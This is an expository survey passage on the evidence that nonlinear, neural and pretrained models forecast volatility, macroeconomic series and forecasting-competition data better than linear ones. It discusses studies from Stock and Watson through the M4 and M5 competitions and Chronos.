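Brini did not include GARCH models of daily returns, but did include the multiplicative error model, whose equation has the same form as GARCH(1,1) with realized volatility in place of squared returns. One day ahead, its loss was within 2% of Log-HAR's. This is good evidence that GARCH forecasts less accurately than HAR at short horizons mainly because squared returns are less accurate data. A month ahead, the gap grew to 13%, so the GARCH form may describe slow changes in volatility less well.

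Only the smallest pretrained model, Tiny Time Mixers, beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, by 1% to 2%. For the daily and weekly forecasts, most of this advantage came from a more accurate average level. Nearly all the models forecast too low a variance, which QLIKE penalizes heavily. When Brini corrected the level of every model's forecasts, the advantage disappeared for the daily and weekly forecasts but remained for the monthly ones. Several other pretrained models beat Log-HAR on mean squared error but not on QLIKE, so the ranking also depends on the scoring rule.

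An equal-weight average of Log-HAR and Tiny Time Mixers was as accurate as the best single model, because the two make different errors. Brini estimated that the pretrained model's advantage over Log-HAR was worth a few hundredths of a percentage point a year, before trading costs, to an investor who adjusts a portfolio to keep its volatility constant.

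## Nonlinear models on hundreds of macroeconomic series

A result for one series, such as US output, may depend on a few unusual quarters. In the late 1990s, economists began running dozens of models on hundreds of macroeconomic series. In the two largest comparisons, linear autoregressions performed best on average. Nonlinear models did well on some series and badly on others, and the average of many nonlinear forecasts did better than any one nonlinear model.

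### Forecasts of 215 monthly US series

Stock and Watson (1999), in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, forecast 215 monthly US series one, six and twelve months ahead. The series ranged from production and consumption to credit and share returns, and most ran from 1959 to 1996. Every model used only the series' own past. There were 49 methods, in four classes:

- linear autoregressions
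- exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives less weight to older ones
- neural networks with one or two layers of hidden units
- LSTAR models, the smooth transition models in which a logistic curve governs the change of regime

Stock and Watson also pooled forecasts from different models in several ways, which brought the total to 63.

They imitated a real forecaster by making new forecasts every month once 120 months of data were available, using only earlier observations to choose and estimate the models. They also fitted a separate equation for each horizon. The 12-month equation relates each value directly to values at least a year older, so it avoids the simulation that nonlinear models otherwise need to forecast more than one step ahead.

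The best single method was an autoregression with a pretest for a unit root. A series has a unit root if shocks affect its level permanently, as they do in a random walk. The forecaster models the changes in the series if the test indicates a unit root, and the level if it doesn't. This choice matters a lot at long horizons. Suppose a monthly series is 10 points above its average. An AR(1) for the level with a slope of 0.95 forecasts that it will be 0.95¹² × 10 = 5.4 points above average in a year, while a random walk forecasts 10.

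According to *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics*, these autoregressions forecast better six months ahead than a range of neural networks and LSTAR models. They also typically did much better than a forecast of no change. Many of the series were therefore predictable, unlike most exchange rates, but a simple linear model captured much of that predictability.

Kock and Teräsvirta describe a ranking of all 63 methods by average absolute, squared and cubed error. The best neural network came about tenth, and the best LSTAR model was usually lower. The best linear models beat the LSTAR models, and beyond one month they beat the networks too. The specificity argument correctly implies that a network should beat an LSTAR model, because it can represent more patterns. But it also implies that the network should beat a linear autoregression, and at six and twelve months even the best network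 did not.

### Why pooled nonlinear forecasts did well

Combinations of nonlinear forecasts had a much better record than the individual models in them. One month ahead, the combination of all nonlinear models for the levels of the series was among the five most accurate methods in 53% of cases, and the combination for changes in 51%. If all 63 methods had been equally good, each would have reached the top five about 8% of the time. No other method reached it nearly as often at this horizon. At six and twelve months, the figures for the nonlinear combinations fell to between 30% and 34%, and combinations of linear models did about as well.

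Kock and Teräsvirta conclude that the series contained some usable nonlinearity, but it was "too diffuse" for a single nonlinear model to capture. For example, a series might have a slight threshold effect, a few bursts and a slow change in its average. A model built for one of these would improve forecasts little, while an average of several models could pick up something from each. In 1998, Ted Jaditz and colleagues had found a similar pattern in US industrial production. Their nearest-neighbour forecasts were not the most accurate individually, but combining them improved accuracy.

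This is the reading most favourable to the specificity argument, because it implies that each model misses patterns that others catch. But pooling can also work when all the models capture the same pattern, because their estimation errors partly cancel out. Suppose the lowest possible MSFE is 1. A linear autoregression has an MSFE of 1.09, with 0.05 due to the nonlinearity it misses and 0.04 to estimation error. Each of 20 nonlinear models has the right form, but estimation error raises its MSFE to 1.15, so each one loses to the linear model. If their estimation errors have correlations of 0.3, averaging the 20 forecasts reduces the 0.15 to

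0.15 × (0.3 + 0.7/20) = 0.05

The pooled forecast then has an MSFE of 1.05 and beats the linear model. The top-five counts are consistent with both this explanation and the "diffuse" one. But they suggest that nonlinear terms helped at the one-month horizon, since pooling could cancel errors in the linear forecasts just as well, and the pooled linear forecasts did worse.

Combining forecasts can improve them without any nonlinearity. *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) used up to 73 predictors per country, such as interest rates and share prices. Forecasts from individual predictors were on average worse than an autoregression, but combinations of them were often better. Simple combinations such as the mean were among the most successful.

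Later evidence on pooling nonlinear models is mixed. In Anders Kock's 2009 study of 47 series from the G7 and Scandinavian countries, pooled nonlinear forecasts were on average more accurate than those from linear autoregressions. Massimiliano Marcellino's 2004 study of euro-area countries gave less consistent support.

### Uneven results on European series

Marcellino had already run 58 models on 480 series from the 12 euro area countries in a 2002 study that did not pool forecasts. Kock and Teräsvirta report that no neural network or LSTAR model ranked in the top ten across all 480 series. On individual series, however, these models reached the top ten more often than linear autoregressions did. The nonlinear models must therefore have done badly on many of the other series.

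A model with such an uneven record will often beat a linear model even if it is worse on average. Suppose the linear model's MSFE averages 1.00 across series with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the nonlinear model's averages 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the two vary independently, the nonlinear model has the lower MSFE on 31% of the series. A forecaster benefits from this only by knowing in advance which series those will be.

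Marcellino (2002), in *Forecasting EMU Macroeconomic Variables*, repeated the exercise on 15 quarterly series for the euro area as a whole, including GDP, prices, interest rates and the real exchange rate. The data began in 1970, and the forecasts covered 1990 to 1997. Adding countries together might smooth out nonlinear movements, but he thought that shocks common to all of them, such as the disinflation of the early 1980s, could also create nonlinearity. Linear models again did best on average at every horizon. Yet a network or LSTAR model had the lowest MSFE for 40% of the series, and these models did best on the components of GDP and the real exchange rate.

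Of the 58 models, 12 were LSTAR models and 15 were neural networks, or 47% of the total. If the most accurate model for each series had been a matter of luck, these two classes would therefore have been the most accurate for about 47% of the series, slightly more than the actual 40%.

Estimation error alone could account for their poor average. Under the earlier rule, each coefficient adds about 1/n of the shock variance to the MSFE. The rule is only approximate for nonlinear models, but it shows how much estimation error depends on the length of the series. The table applies it to models with two lags, with columns for the start of Marcellino's test period for the euro area and for the start and end of Stock and Watson's sample.

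| Model with two lags | Coefficients | 80 quarters | 120 months | 450 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 3 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| LSTAR | 8 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Neural network with two hidden units | 11 | 14% | 9% | 2% |

A network estimated on 80 quarters has to capture nonlinearity worth about 10% of the shock variance just to match the linear model, while one estimated on 450 months needs to capture less than 2%. Estimation error is therefore a convincing explanation for the European results, but it explains less of the networks' failure on the longer US series. The nonlinearity in a typical US series was probably weak as well.

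### The size of the gains for US inflation

Marcellino's *A benchmark for models of growth and inflation* measures the size of the accuracy gains, which rankings don't show. It compares 55 models' forecasts of US inflation and GDP growth from 1980 to 2004. The best nonlinear model lowered the forecast loss by 5% to 15% for inflation, and by less for GDP growth, compared with carefully specified linear models. Marcellino identified the best models after seeing the results, so a forecaster choosing in advance would have gained less. Still, some of the improvements for inflation were statistically significant.

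These results used the latest revised data. Marcellino then repeated the comparison with the figures available at the time of each forecast. He had thought that flexible models might cope better with errors in the early figures, or might fit one release too closely and go wrong after a revision. The flexible models' forecasts got worse, and linear models were consistently the best.

Improving the linear benchmark could reduce forecast errors far more than adding nonlinear terms. For three-year-ahead forecasts of GDP growth, a linear model with four lags and a trend had an MSFE 46% below that of an AR(1). A nonlinear model could therefore beat the AR(1) by a wide margin and still be less accurate than the better linear model.

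### Testing for linearity before using a nonlinear model

Stock and Watson applied every model to every series, including series that may have been linear. Timo Teräsvirta, Dick van Dijk and Marcelo Medeiros tried a more selective approach in 2005. They used 47 monthly series from the G7 countries, covering industrial production, unemployment, exports, imports, inflation, money and short-term interest rates. As Kock and Teräsvirta describe it, the procedure was:

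1. Test whether the series is linear, against either an LSTAR model or a neural network as the alternative.
2. If the test does not reject linearity, forecast with a linear autoregression.
3. If it does, choose the details of the nonlinear model from the data and estimate it.
4. Forecast every month, up to 12 months ahead, by running the one-month model forward.
5. Repeat the test and choose the model again every 12 months.

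The test never rejected linearity for some series, and for others the form of the model changed as new data arrived. Teräsvirta and his co-authors also ran nonlinear models whose form and lags stayed fixed. These had higher RMSFEs than the models chosen by the careful procedure. LSTAR was the best model overall, ahead of the linear autoregression and the network, but other models were clearly better for some combinations of country and variable.

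In Stock and Watson's study, LSTAR models forecast better than neural networks, which is hard to reconcile with the specificity argument. An LSTAR model can represent only a gradual change between two autoregressions, whereas a neural network can approximate that pattern and many others. If a narrow form were the main problem, the neural networks should have forecast better. The way a forecaster selects and specifies a model may therefore matter at least as much as the range of patterns the model can represent.

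The comparison has some limits. The tests rejected linearity somewhat more often against the LSTAR alternative than against the network, so LSTAR replaced the linear model more often. A network might have done better with a different test. The two studies also differ in more than the linearity test, since Stock and Watson fitted a separate equation for each horizon. Marcellino, Stock and Watson found in 2006 that running a one-month model forward was more accurate than this on average for 170 US series, but they tested only linear models.

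LSTAR models did well on unemployment rates both here and in Marcellino's study of 480 series. Because this success recurred in different data, it is less likely to be luck. It also fits the results for US unemployment, where nonlinear models helped mainly when the rate was rising fast.

### Trimming explosive forecasts

In every study that used them, neural networks could produce a few absurd forecasts. Stock and Watson replaced any forecast outside the range of past observations with the average of the series. Marcellino forecast no change whenever a model predicted a larger change than any seen before. Norman Swanson and Halbert White had introduced a similar rule in the 1990s, which they called an insanity filter.

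A single bad forecast can outweigh many good ones. Suppose the linear model's MSFE is 1, and a network's average squared error is 0.9 over 99 forecasts. If the network misses the next outcome by 10, its MSFE over all 100 forecasts is

(99 × 0.9 + 100)/100 = 1.89

A 10% gain has become an 89% loss. Marcellino trimmed the forecasts so that a few estimation failures would not bias the comparison against the nonlinear models in this way.

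A neural network's forecasts can explode even when the series looks stable. The networks in these studies combine a linear autoregression with hidden units whose output is bounded. Within the range of past data, the hidden units can offset a linear slope that is too steep. Outside that range, their output hardly changes, so the forecast depends mainly on the linear part. If its slope is 1.1, the forecast moves 10% further from its equilibrium each month and is about three times as far away after a year. Polynomial terms are unbounded, and Kock and Teräsvirta warn that estimated polynomial models are generally explosive and of little use except perhaps at very short horizons.

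A flexible model can approximate any pattern only where there are data. Outside that range, its forecasts depend on the shape of the chosen function, which there are few data to test. A linear autoregression also extrapolates, but a forecaster can check from its coefficients whether it is stable.

Trimming can also remove a correct forecast of an extreme event. For example, the US unemployment rate in April 2020 was far above the previous post-war peak of 10.8%, so Stock and Watson's rule would have replaced an accurate forecast with the historical average. Nonlinear models should also have their greatest advantage in forecasting large movements. The choice of fallback matters too. In Kock and Teräsvirta's simulated sunspot series, the no-change rule curbed the explosive five-year forecasts, but it made the forecasts of networks fitted directly to that horizon much less accurate.

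### Why a good fit did not carry over to new data

Ramsey, in *If Nonlinear Models Cannot Forecast, What Use Are They?* (1996), called the record of improvement over linear models "at best meager". He attributed this partly to local overfitting, especially in methods that assume no functional form. Their forecasts closely follow the data in each small region, so if only five past months resemble the present, the forecast may reflect chance events in those months.

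Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, show how easily a network can overfit. They forecast nine quarterly US series, such as unemployment, corporate profits and industrial production. Their largest network had five hidden units and used five lags of each of three variables. This required 101 coefficients, but the estimation windows contained only about 40 to 76 quarters. Estimating all the coefficients by least squares would fit past data almost perfectly but lead to what they call "disastrous performance out-of-sample".

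They therefore built each network in stages. They first added variables to a linear regression as long as this improved the Schwarz criterion (BIC). They then tried hidden units one at a time and stopped when the criterion no longer improved. If no hidden unit improved it, the model stayed linear. They used first-published data and forecast 45 quarters from 1982 to 1993.

Even with these precautions, linear models with several variables often forecast better than the networks. Both kinds of model could use the same variables, so the networks' weaker forecasts were not due to a lack of information. Swanson and White also found that the Schwarz criterion, calculated on past data, did not reliably identify the model that would forecast best.

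In a review of economic forecasting, Elliott and Timmermann point out that overfitting can be a problem even when the forecaster knows the true process. If its coefficients have to be estimated, a simpler but wrong model may forecast better. They consider this part of the reason no single method dominates economic forecasting. In Lundbergh and Teräsvirta's simulation, for example, a linear model of changes eventually beat the correct smooth transition model.

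Ramsey's other explanation was that open systems, which outside events keep affecting, cannot be forecast. Economies are partly open in this sense. A model of inflation fitted to the 1960s might describe that decade perfectly and still fail after the oil embargo of 1973, whatever its functional form.

Forecasters can respond to such changes by discarding old data, as Swanson and White did when they estimated their models on fixed windows of recent quarters. But a shorter window increases estimation error. Under the 1/n rule, a linear model with six coefficients loses about 8% to estimation error with 76 quarters and 15% with 40. A flexible model loses more because it has more to estimate, so it is harder to keep up to date in a changing economy.

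### Pretrained models on macroeconomic data

Pretrained networks could avoid much of this estimation error, since their developers estimate them on many other series. However, they are difficult to test on historical data because their training data may include the outcomes being forecast, or revised figures that were not available at the time. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) notes that revisions to US GDP growth have averaged more than one percentage point at an annual rate.

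They designed a small network with one million parameters to avoid both problems. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series, then adapted it to economic data using more artificial series, simulated from models estimated only on figures published by each forecast date. This second step takes nine minutes, so a forecaster can repeat it whenever new data come out.

In a real-time test on a standard database of monthly US series, the MACROCAST network beat an AR(1) for roughly 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, and for 86% of series one month ahead. It also beat two linear methods, a Bayesian vector autoregression, which forecasts several variables from one another's past while keeping the coefficients close to plausible values, and a dynamic factor model, which summarises many series in a few common movements. It matched or beat Chronos-2, a much larger pretrained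 network from Amazon.

MACROCAST's win over the AR(1) is weak evidence of nonlinearity. An AR(1) has only one lag and, as Marcellino's results for GDP growth show, can be a poor linear benchmark. The wins over the two larger linear methods are more informative, because those methods also use information from other series. But the network learned about the economy from artificial data generated by vector autoregressions and factor models, which are normally linear, and by linear models of single series. MACROCAST may therefore have succeeded partly by combining what it learned from many linear models while keeping estimation error small. The share of wins also doesn't show how large the gains were.

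Carriero and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Pablo Guerrón-Quintana and co-authors, that compared Chronos-2 with a Bayesian vector autoregression on small, medium and large sets of US variables. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. Nonlinear models should help most in crises, but so would having seen the outcomes in training. Further training on a short economic sample made Chronos-2 worse for most variables and horizons, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. In 2025, Carriero and others had found that such training did little for large networks, whereas hybrids of econometric and pretrained models gave consistent improvements.

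Together, these studies let us see how much the gains depend on the form of the model and how much on the information it uses.

| Comparison | Main difference between the methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and Watson (1999), networks and linear autoregressions | Functional form | Linear better beyond one month |
| Swanson and White, networks and linear models with several variables | Functional form | Linear often better |
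| Stock and Watson (2004), pooled forecasts and an autoregression | More predictors | Pooled forecasts often better |
| Carriero and colleagues, MACROCAST and an AR(1) | Form, training and possibly more predictors | MACROCAST better in about 80% of cases |
| Carriero and colleagues, MACROCAST and linear models of many series | Form and training | MACROCAST better |

A cleaner test would give a pretrained network only the past of each series and use observations made after its training ended. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, ran such a test on TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter network that Google released in August 2026. They cite a 2025 review of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, in which only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

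The pretrained network TimesFM-3 and classical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in forecast accuracy on 101 macroeconomic series observed after the network's documented training data. In simulations of a linear seasonal process with at least four years of monthly data, automatically chosen ARIMA models were 21% to 24% more accurate than the network. Pretraining kept TimesFM-3 competitive on the real series without fitting any new coefficients, but the network's greater flexibility brought no measurable gain over models that use the same past values.

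## Forecasting competitions and general-purpose nonlinear methods

If bilinear and threshold models gained little because each fits only one pattern, methods that assume no pattern should forecast clearly better. Neural networks trained on one series at a time have seldom done so, except when the nonlinearity was strong and the noise small. Flexible methods began to win large forecasting competitions around 2018, when forecasters trained one model on thousands of series. This gave the models far more data, so their success is only partial evidence that a flexible functional form improves forecasts.

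### How a neural network learns its form

In forecasting, a typical neural network passes several weighted sums of past values through a fixed curve and adds up the results. Büyükşahin and Ertekin (2018), in *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data*, write it as:

yₜ = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ f(w₀ⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ yₜ₋ᵢ) + eₜ

Here f is the curve, often S-shaped, and each j is a hidden unit. The weights w determine where each curve bends and how steeply, so with enough units the sum can take almost any shape.

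Many networks now use f(x) = max(0, x), which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. Two such units can reproduce exactly the earlier threshold model with slopes of 0.3 and 0.9:

forecast = 0.9 max(0, yₜ₋₁) − 0.3 max(0, −yₜ₋₁)

After a value of 2 the forecast is 1.8, and after −2 it is −0.6, as before, but the forecaster does not have to specify a threshold at zero. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the squared errors. It usually stops when the errors on separate validation data stop falling, because further training would mostly fit noise.

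Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, describe a 1998 study by Julian Faraway and Chris Chatfield in which neural networks trained on airline data often failed to converge. When training did converge, it did not find the best weights, and some networks fitted past data well but forecast new data poorly.

Flexible models also need a lot of data. A network with p lags and H hidden units has H(p + 1) + H + 1 weights. With seven lags and five hidden units, that is 46 weights, compared with eight coefficients for a linear autoregression with the same lags. *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks* (Kourentzes and Crone, 2010) surveyed 126 papers and found a median sample of 234 observations, while a tenth of the samples had about 68 or fewer. It cites a study by Ina Markham and Terry Rakes in which networks beat linear regression on large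 samples but lost to it on small ones.

### Zhang's hybrid on sunspots, lynx and the pound

In the 2003 paper that made the specificity argument, Zhang treated each series as the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part. His hybrid works as follows:

1. Fit an ARIMA model, a linear model of past values and past shocks that can also be applied to the changes in a series.
2. Calculate its errors.
3. Train a neural network to predict the next error from the last few.
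4. Add the predicted error to the linear forecast.

If the linear model forecasts 4 and the network predicts an error of 0.5, the hybrid forecast is 4.5.

Zhang tested the hybrid on three series, each divided once into an estimation period and a test period. The table shows the MSFEs of his one-step forecasts. The lynx figures are for the logarithms of the data, the pound figures are in units of 0.00001, and the linear model for the pound is a random walk. The last column comes from Büyükşahin and Ertekin, who repeated the experiment and averaged 50 runs because the results depend on the random starting weights.

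| Series and test period | Linear model | Network | Hybrid | Hybrid's gain over linear | Gain when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots, 67 years | 306 | 351 | 280 | 8% | 6% |
| Lynx, 14 years | 0.0205 | 0.0205 | 0.0172 | 16% | 25% |
| Pound–dollar rate, 52 weeks | 4.53 | 4.53 | 4.36 | 4% | 2% |

The network alone is the more direct test of the argument, and it gave no useful improvement over the linear model. Its forecasts were about as accurate for the lynx and pound series, and its MSFE was 15% higher for sunspots. A flexible form was therefore not enough to improve on a linear one, even for the lynx and sunspot series, which have well-known nonlinear cycles.

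The hybrid did better on all three series, but with a single test period for each, the gains could easily be due to chance. If two equally accurate models had errors with a correlation of 0.9, as assumed earlier, the ratio of their MSFEs would have a standard error of about 11% for sunspots, 23% for the lynx and 12% for the pound. Each of Zhang's gains is smaller than the standard error for its series. Over the first six months of the pound test, the hybrid's advantage over the random walk was less than 0.1%.

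Büyükşahin and Ertekin also reported much larger gains from empirical mode decomposition, which splits a series into several smoother ones before forecasting. With this step, even the linear model's MSFE for the pound fell by 90%. Such an improvement on a random walk would make currency trading extremely profitable. The gains probably arose because they decomposed the whole series, including the test weeks. The method draws smooth curves through the peaks and troughs of a series, so the components for one week depend partly on values from later weeks.

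### Threshold and bilinear forecasts for the same years

Zhang compared the hybrid only with its two parts. He did not test a bilinear or threshold model, although he argued that such models are too narrow. In forecasts that other researchers have published for the same years, the older models did better than the hybrid on the lynx and sunspot data.

*Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Kajitani, Hipel and McLeod, 2005) used the same last 14 years of the lynx series. The table combines its results with Zhang's.

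| Model | Tested by | MSFE on the logged lynx series |
|---|---|---|
| AR(12) | Zhang | 0.0205 |
| Network with 46 weights | Zhang | 0.0205 |
| AR(2) | Kajitani and colleagues | 0.0180 |
| Hybrid | Zhang | 0.0172 |
| Tong's threshold model | Kajitani and colleagues | 0.0149 |
| Network with nine weights | Kajitani and colleagues | 0.0130 |

Most of the hybrid's advantage disappears when the benchmark is an AR(2) instead of an AR(12). Its MSFE was 16% lower than the AR(12)'s but only 4% lower than the AR(2)'s, the kind of model Moran had fitted in 1953. Tong's threshold model had an MSFE 13% lower than the hybrid's.

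The best network in the table is the smaller one, with two lags and two hidden units. Its MSFE was 37% below that of Zhang's larger network, which had roughly one weight for every two years of data. This fits the estimation-error explanation well, but the smaller network's advantage over the threshold model was not statistically significant.

The way researchers choose a network can matter as much as its form. Kajitani and colleagues obtained an MSFE of 0.0130 when they chose the validation period without using the test years. The same type of network scored 0.0090 when they picked the version with the lowest test error, a choice no forecaster could have made in advance. *Time Series Forecasting using Least Square Support Vector Machine* (Ismail and Shabri, 2014) later listed 0.0090 as the network's score and reported 0.0030 for its own flexible method. A gain that large is hard to trust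 because it rests on 14 observations that modellers had been studying for 60 years.

Zhang also reported sunspot forecasts for 1921 to 1955, for which the hybrid's MSFE was 187. In Moeanaddin's comparison for those years, the MSFE was 154 for the threshold model and 134 for the bilinear model. The researchers who designed the threshold and bilinear models had seen some or all of the test years, which may have lowered these errors. The bilinear model also failed badly after 1955. Still, these results do not support the claim that the older models were less accurate because their forms were too narrow.

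### When linear errors contain nothing to learn

Zhang's hybrid can help only if the linear model's errors contain a pattern. In *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested this on nine monthly US series of retail sales and industrial production. They compared a linear autoregression, a neural network and a hybrid over the last 12 months of each series.

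On five of the nine series, either the autoregression or the network had a lower average RMSFE than the hybrid. The hybrid beat the autoregression on six series, but by less than 4% on five of those six. For total retail sales, its RMSFE was 32% higher than the autoregression's. The linear model's errors for that series looked random, so the network's predictions of them mostly added noise.

Averaged over 30 random starts, the networks beat the autoregression on only two series. The best of the 30 starts beat it on eight. A forecaster can't know in advance which start will be best, so the average is the fairer result. Even the average probably overstates the networks' accuracy, because Taskaya-Temizel and Casey seem to have chosen each network from 256 designs by its error in the test period.

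### Networks on simulated nonlinear series

In *A simulation study of artificial neural networks for nonlinear time-series forecasting* (2001), Zhang, Patuwo and Hu generated data from several nonlinear processes, including bilinear and threshold ones, so they knew each series was nonlinear. They varied the number of lags, the number of hidden units and the sample size. Neural networks forecast these series well, while linear methods were less suitable. The number of lags mattered much more than the number of hidden units, and larger samples reduced overfitting.

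This is good evidence that one type of model can learn several patterns, but the comparison was with linear models, so it doesn't show whether a network would beat a bilinear model on bilinear data. The importance of lags is consistent with the earlier calculation for a threshold model forecasting a bilinear series.

*An investigation of neural networks for linear time-series forecasting* (2001) found that networks were also quite competent at forecasting linear series, both simulated and real. So a forecaster doesn't always lose much by using a network on a linear series, if the network is small enough for the sample.

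### The Santa Fe competition

Open competitions reduce one source of bias because entrants forecast values they have not seen. In 1991, Neil Gershenfeld and Andreas Weigend started one through the Santa Fe Institute. Its six data sets included a laser's brightness, the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the dollar, and Bach's last, unfinished fugue.

The laser series is one of the clearest successes for flexible methods. Its oscillations grow, collapse and start to grow again. Entrants received 1,000 observations and had to forecast the next 100. Eric Wan won with a neural network whose MSFE was about 3% of the variance of the series. Tim Sauer came second, at about 8%, with local linear regressions on similar past episodes. His method is closely related to the nearest-neighbour method that Diebold and Nason used on exchange rates. Several other networks did no better than forecasting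 the average.

Similar methods predicted the laser data very well but failed on the Swiss franc data, where no entry did appreciably better than a random walk. The laser follows a nearly deterministic physical process, so a model that captures its nonlinearity can predict almost all of the variation.

### M3 and M4: networks against simple averages

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the M competitions, a series of forecasting competitions on business and economic data. M3, whose results appeared in 2000, tested 24 methods on 3,003 series. The most accurate was the Theta method, which Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed to be equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift. The only neural network was less accurate than an average of the forecasts from three exponential smoothing methods.

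Better networks did not change this result. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared machine learning and statistical methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3. The statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon.

M4 ran from January to May 2018 and had 100,000 series. Its main score, the overall weighted average (OWA), combines two measures of error. The sMAPE divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. The MASE divides the average absolute error by that of a naive forecast in the estimation period. The OWA compares both with Naive2, a forecast of no change apart from seasonal movements:

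OWA = ½ (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

The winner's sMAPE was 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for Naive2, and its MASE was 1.54, compared with 1.91. The ratios are 0.84 and 0.80, which average to an OWA of 0.82.

| Method in M4 | OWA | Learned from many series? |
|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN, the winning hybrid | 0.821 | Yes, for the network |
| Weighted combination of nine methods, second place | 0.838 | Yes, for the weights |
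| Average of three exponential smoothing methods | 0.898 | No |
| Naive2 | 1.000 | No |

According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the average of three exponential smoothing methods, and only one beat Naive2. This is strong evidence that a flexible form is not enough by itself to forecast accurately. Many of the series were also very short. Half of the yearly ones had fewer than 30 observations, far too few to estimate a separate network for each.

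Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, wrote the winning program. Like Zhang's hybrid, it combines a simple statistical model with a neural network. Exponential smoothing estimates the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately, and the network forecasts the rest. The big difference is that Smyl trained the network globally, meaning on many series together, as *ModelRadar* (2025) notes. *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (2020) reports that the program's sMAPE was close to 10% below that of the benchmark average.

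Smyl's winning hybrid still compares well with newer methods. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested a network whose internal connections are set at random and left unchanged, so only its output weights need estimating. On M4 data, Smyl's hybrid had the lowest OWA, 0.858, and the echo state network came sixth with 0.918.

In 2019, Boris Oreshkin and colleagues showed that a network could do well on the M4 data without exponential smoothing. Their method, N-BEATS, was also trained on many series and had an OWA of 0.795, about 3% below Smyl's. They already had access to the outcomes, so this was an easier test than the competition. The result still shows that the pure machine-learning entries did not fail simply because they lacked a statistical component.

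### One model for many series

Training a flexible model on many series greatly reduces the forecast error added by estimating its weights. Zhang's lynx network had 46 weights and 93 usable years, so by the earlier 1/n rule, estimation raises MSFE by about 50%. Stopping the training early reduces this increase, but it can still be large. If 1,000 similar series of the same length shared one set of weights, the increase would be only about 0.05%.

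Shared weights work well only if the series are similar enough. Suppose every series follows an AR(1) with the same shock variance, but half have a slope of 0.2 and half a slope of 0.8. The best single slope is about 0.64, and using it for every series raises the MSFE by 14% on average compared with using the true slopes. Estimating a separate slope for each series from 50 observations raises it by only about 2%.

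A flexible model trained on all the series can also avoid most of that 14% loss. If its inputs are the last 50 values, which show how persistent a series is, it can forecast persistent series differently from the others. A single linear equation can't do this, because its coefficients stay the same whatever the inputs are.

The shared model has to be nonlinear here even though each series is linear. Flexible models trained on many series may therefore have succeeded mainly by finding the right linear forecast for each one, so their success is weak evidence that the series contain nonlinear patterns that bilinear or threshold models missed.

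Linear models can benefit from shared training too. In 2021, Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman fitted linear autoregressions with one set of coefficients for a whole group of series. These models were competitive with much more complicated methods on standard benchmarks, which suggests that a good part of the improvement since 2018 came from sharing data.

### M5 and the return of thresholds

Entrants in the M5 competition, held in 2020, forecast daily sales at Walmart. The *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) describes 42,840 series, of which 30,490 each tracked the sales of one product in one store. The rest were totals, such as sales by department or state. Entrants could also use prices, holidays and other information.

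The winner averaged several models built with LightGBM, a program for gradient boosting. Gradient boosting fits a small decision tree to the data, fits another to the remaining errors, and continues until the forecasts stop improving. Nearly all of the top 50 entries used LightGBM, and most of the leading entries trained their models on many products together.

Decision trees are built from thresholds. A tree might split the data by whether last week's sales were above ten and then by whether the price has fallen, with a separate forecast for each combination. It is therefore hard to blame thresholds as such for the weak record of threshold models. Gradient boosting can use hundreds of thresholds and choose the variable for each, but it needs far more data than a few hundred quarterly observations of output to do this reliably.

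The winning score was 22% lower than that of the best benchmark, which used exponential smoothing. The winner's error was 53% lower than the benchmark's for total sales, but only 3% lower for single products in single stores. Daily sales of one product are mostly noise, which a flexible method cannot predict any better than a simple one can.

Flexible methods did not guarantee success. In the M5 forecasting competition, only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. The winners also used price and holiday data that the benchmark ignored, so the results don't show how much of their gain came from nonlinearity.

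### The missing bilinear, threshold and ARCH entries

Bilinear, threshold and ARCH models were almost entirely absent from these competitions. The 24 methods in M3 included none of them, and neither did the benchmarks or leading entries in M4 and M5, though a lower-ranked entry may have used one. The most similar method was the adaptive splines that Peter Lewis and colleagues applied in the proceedings of the Santa Fe competition. These splines join sloping lines at thresholds chosen from the data.

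Entrants want to win, so this absence suggests that forecasters expected little from the older models on business data. It is not evidence that the models would have lost. There were also practical reasons to leave them out:

- A threshold model needs a delay, a threshold and a set of lags for each series. With 29 yearly observations and the usual 15% limit, the smaller regime could have as few as five.
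- Bilinear models can produce unstable forecasts, as the sunspot results show. Checking 100,000 of them by hand would be impossible.
- ARCH would have had almost no effect on the point forecasts that M3 and M5 scored. It could have helped with the prediction intervals in M4, but the two most accurate entries already produced very good intervals without it.

The competitions can therefore test whether flexible methods beat simple linear ones, but not whether they beat bilinear or threshold models.

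### Pretrained models and their benchmarks

Pretrained models are trained on many series and can then forecast series outside that collection. In 2024, Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues at Amazon tested their Chronos models on 27 data sets not used in training. On average, the larger models forecast more accurately than statistical methods fitted to each series, and about as accurately as networks trained on each data set.

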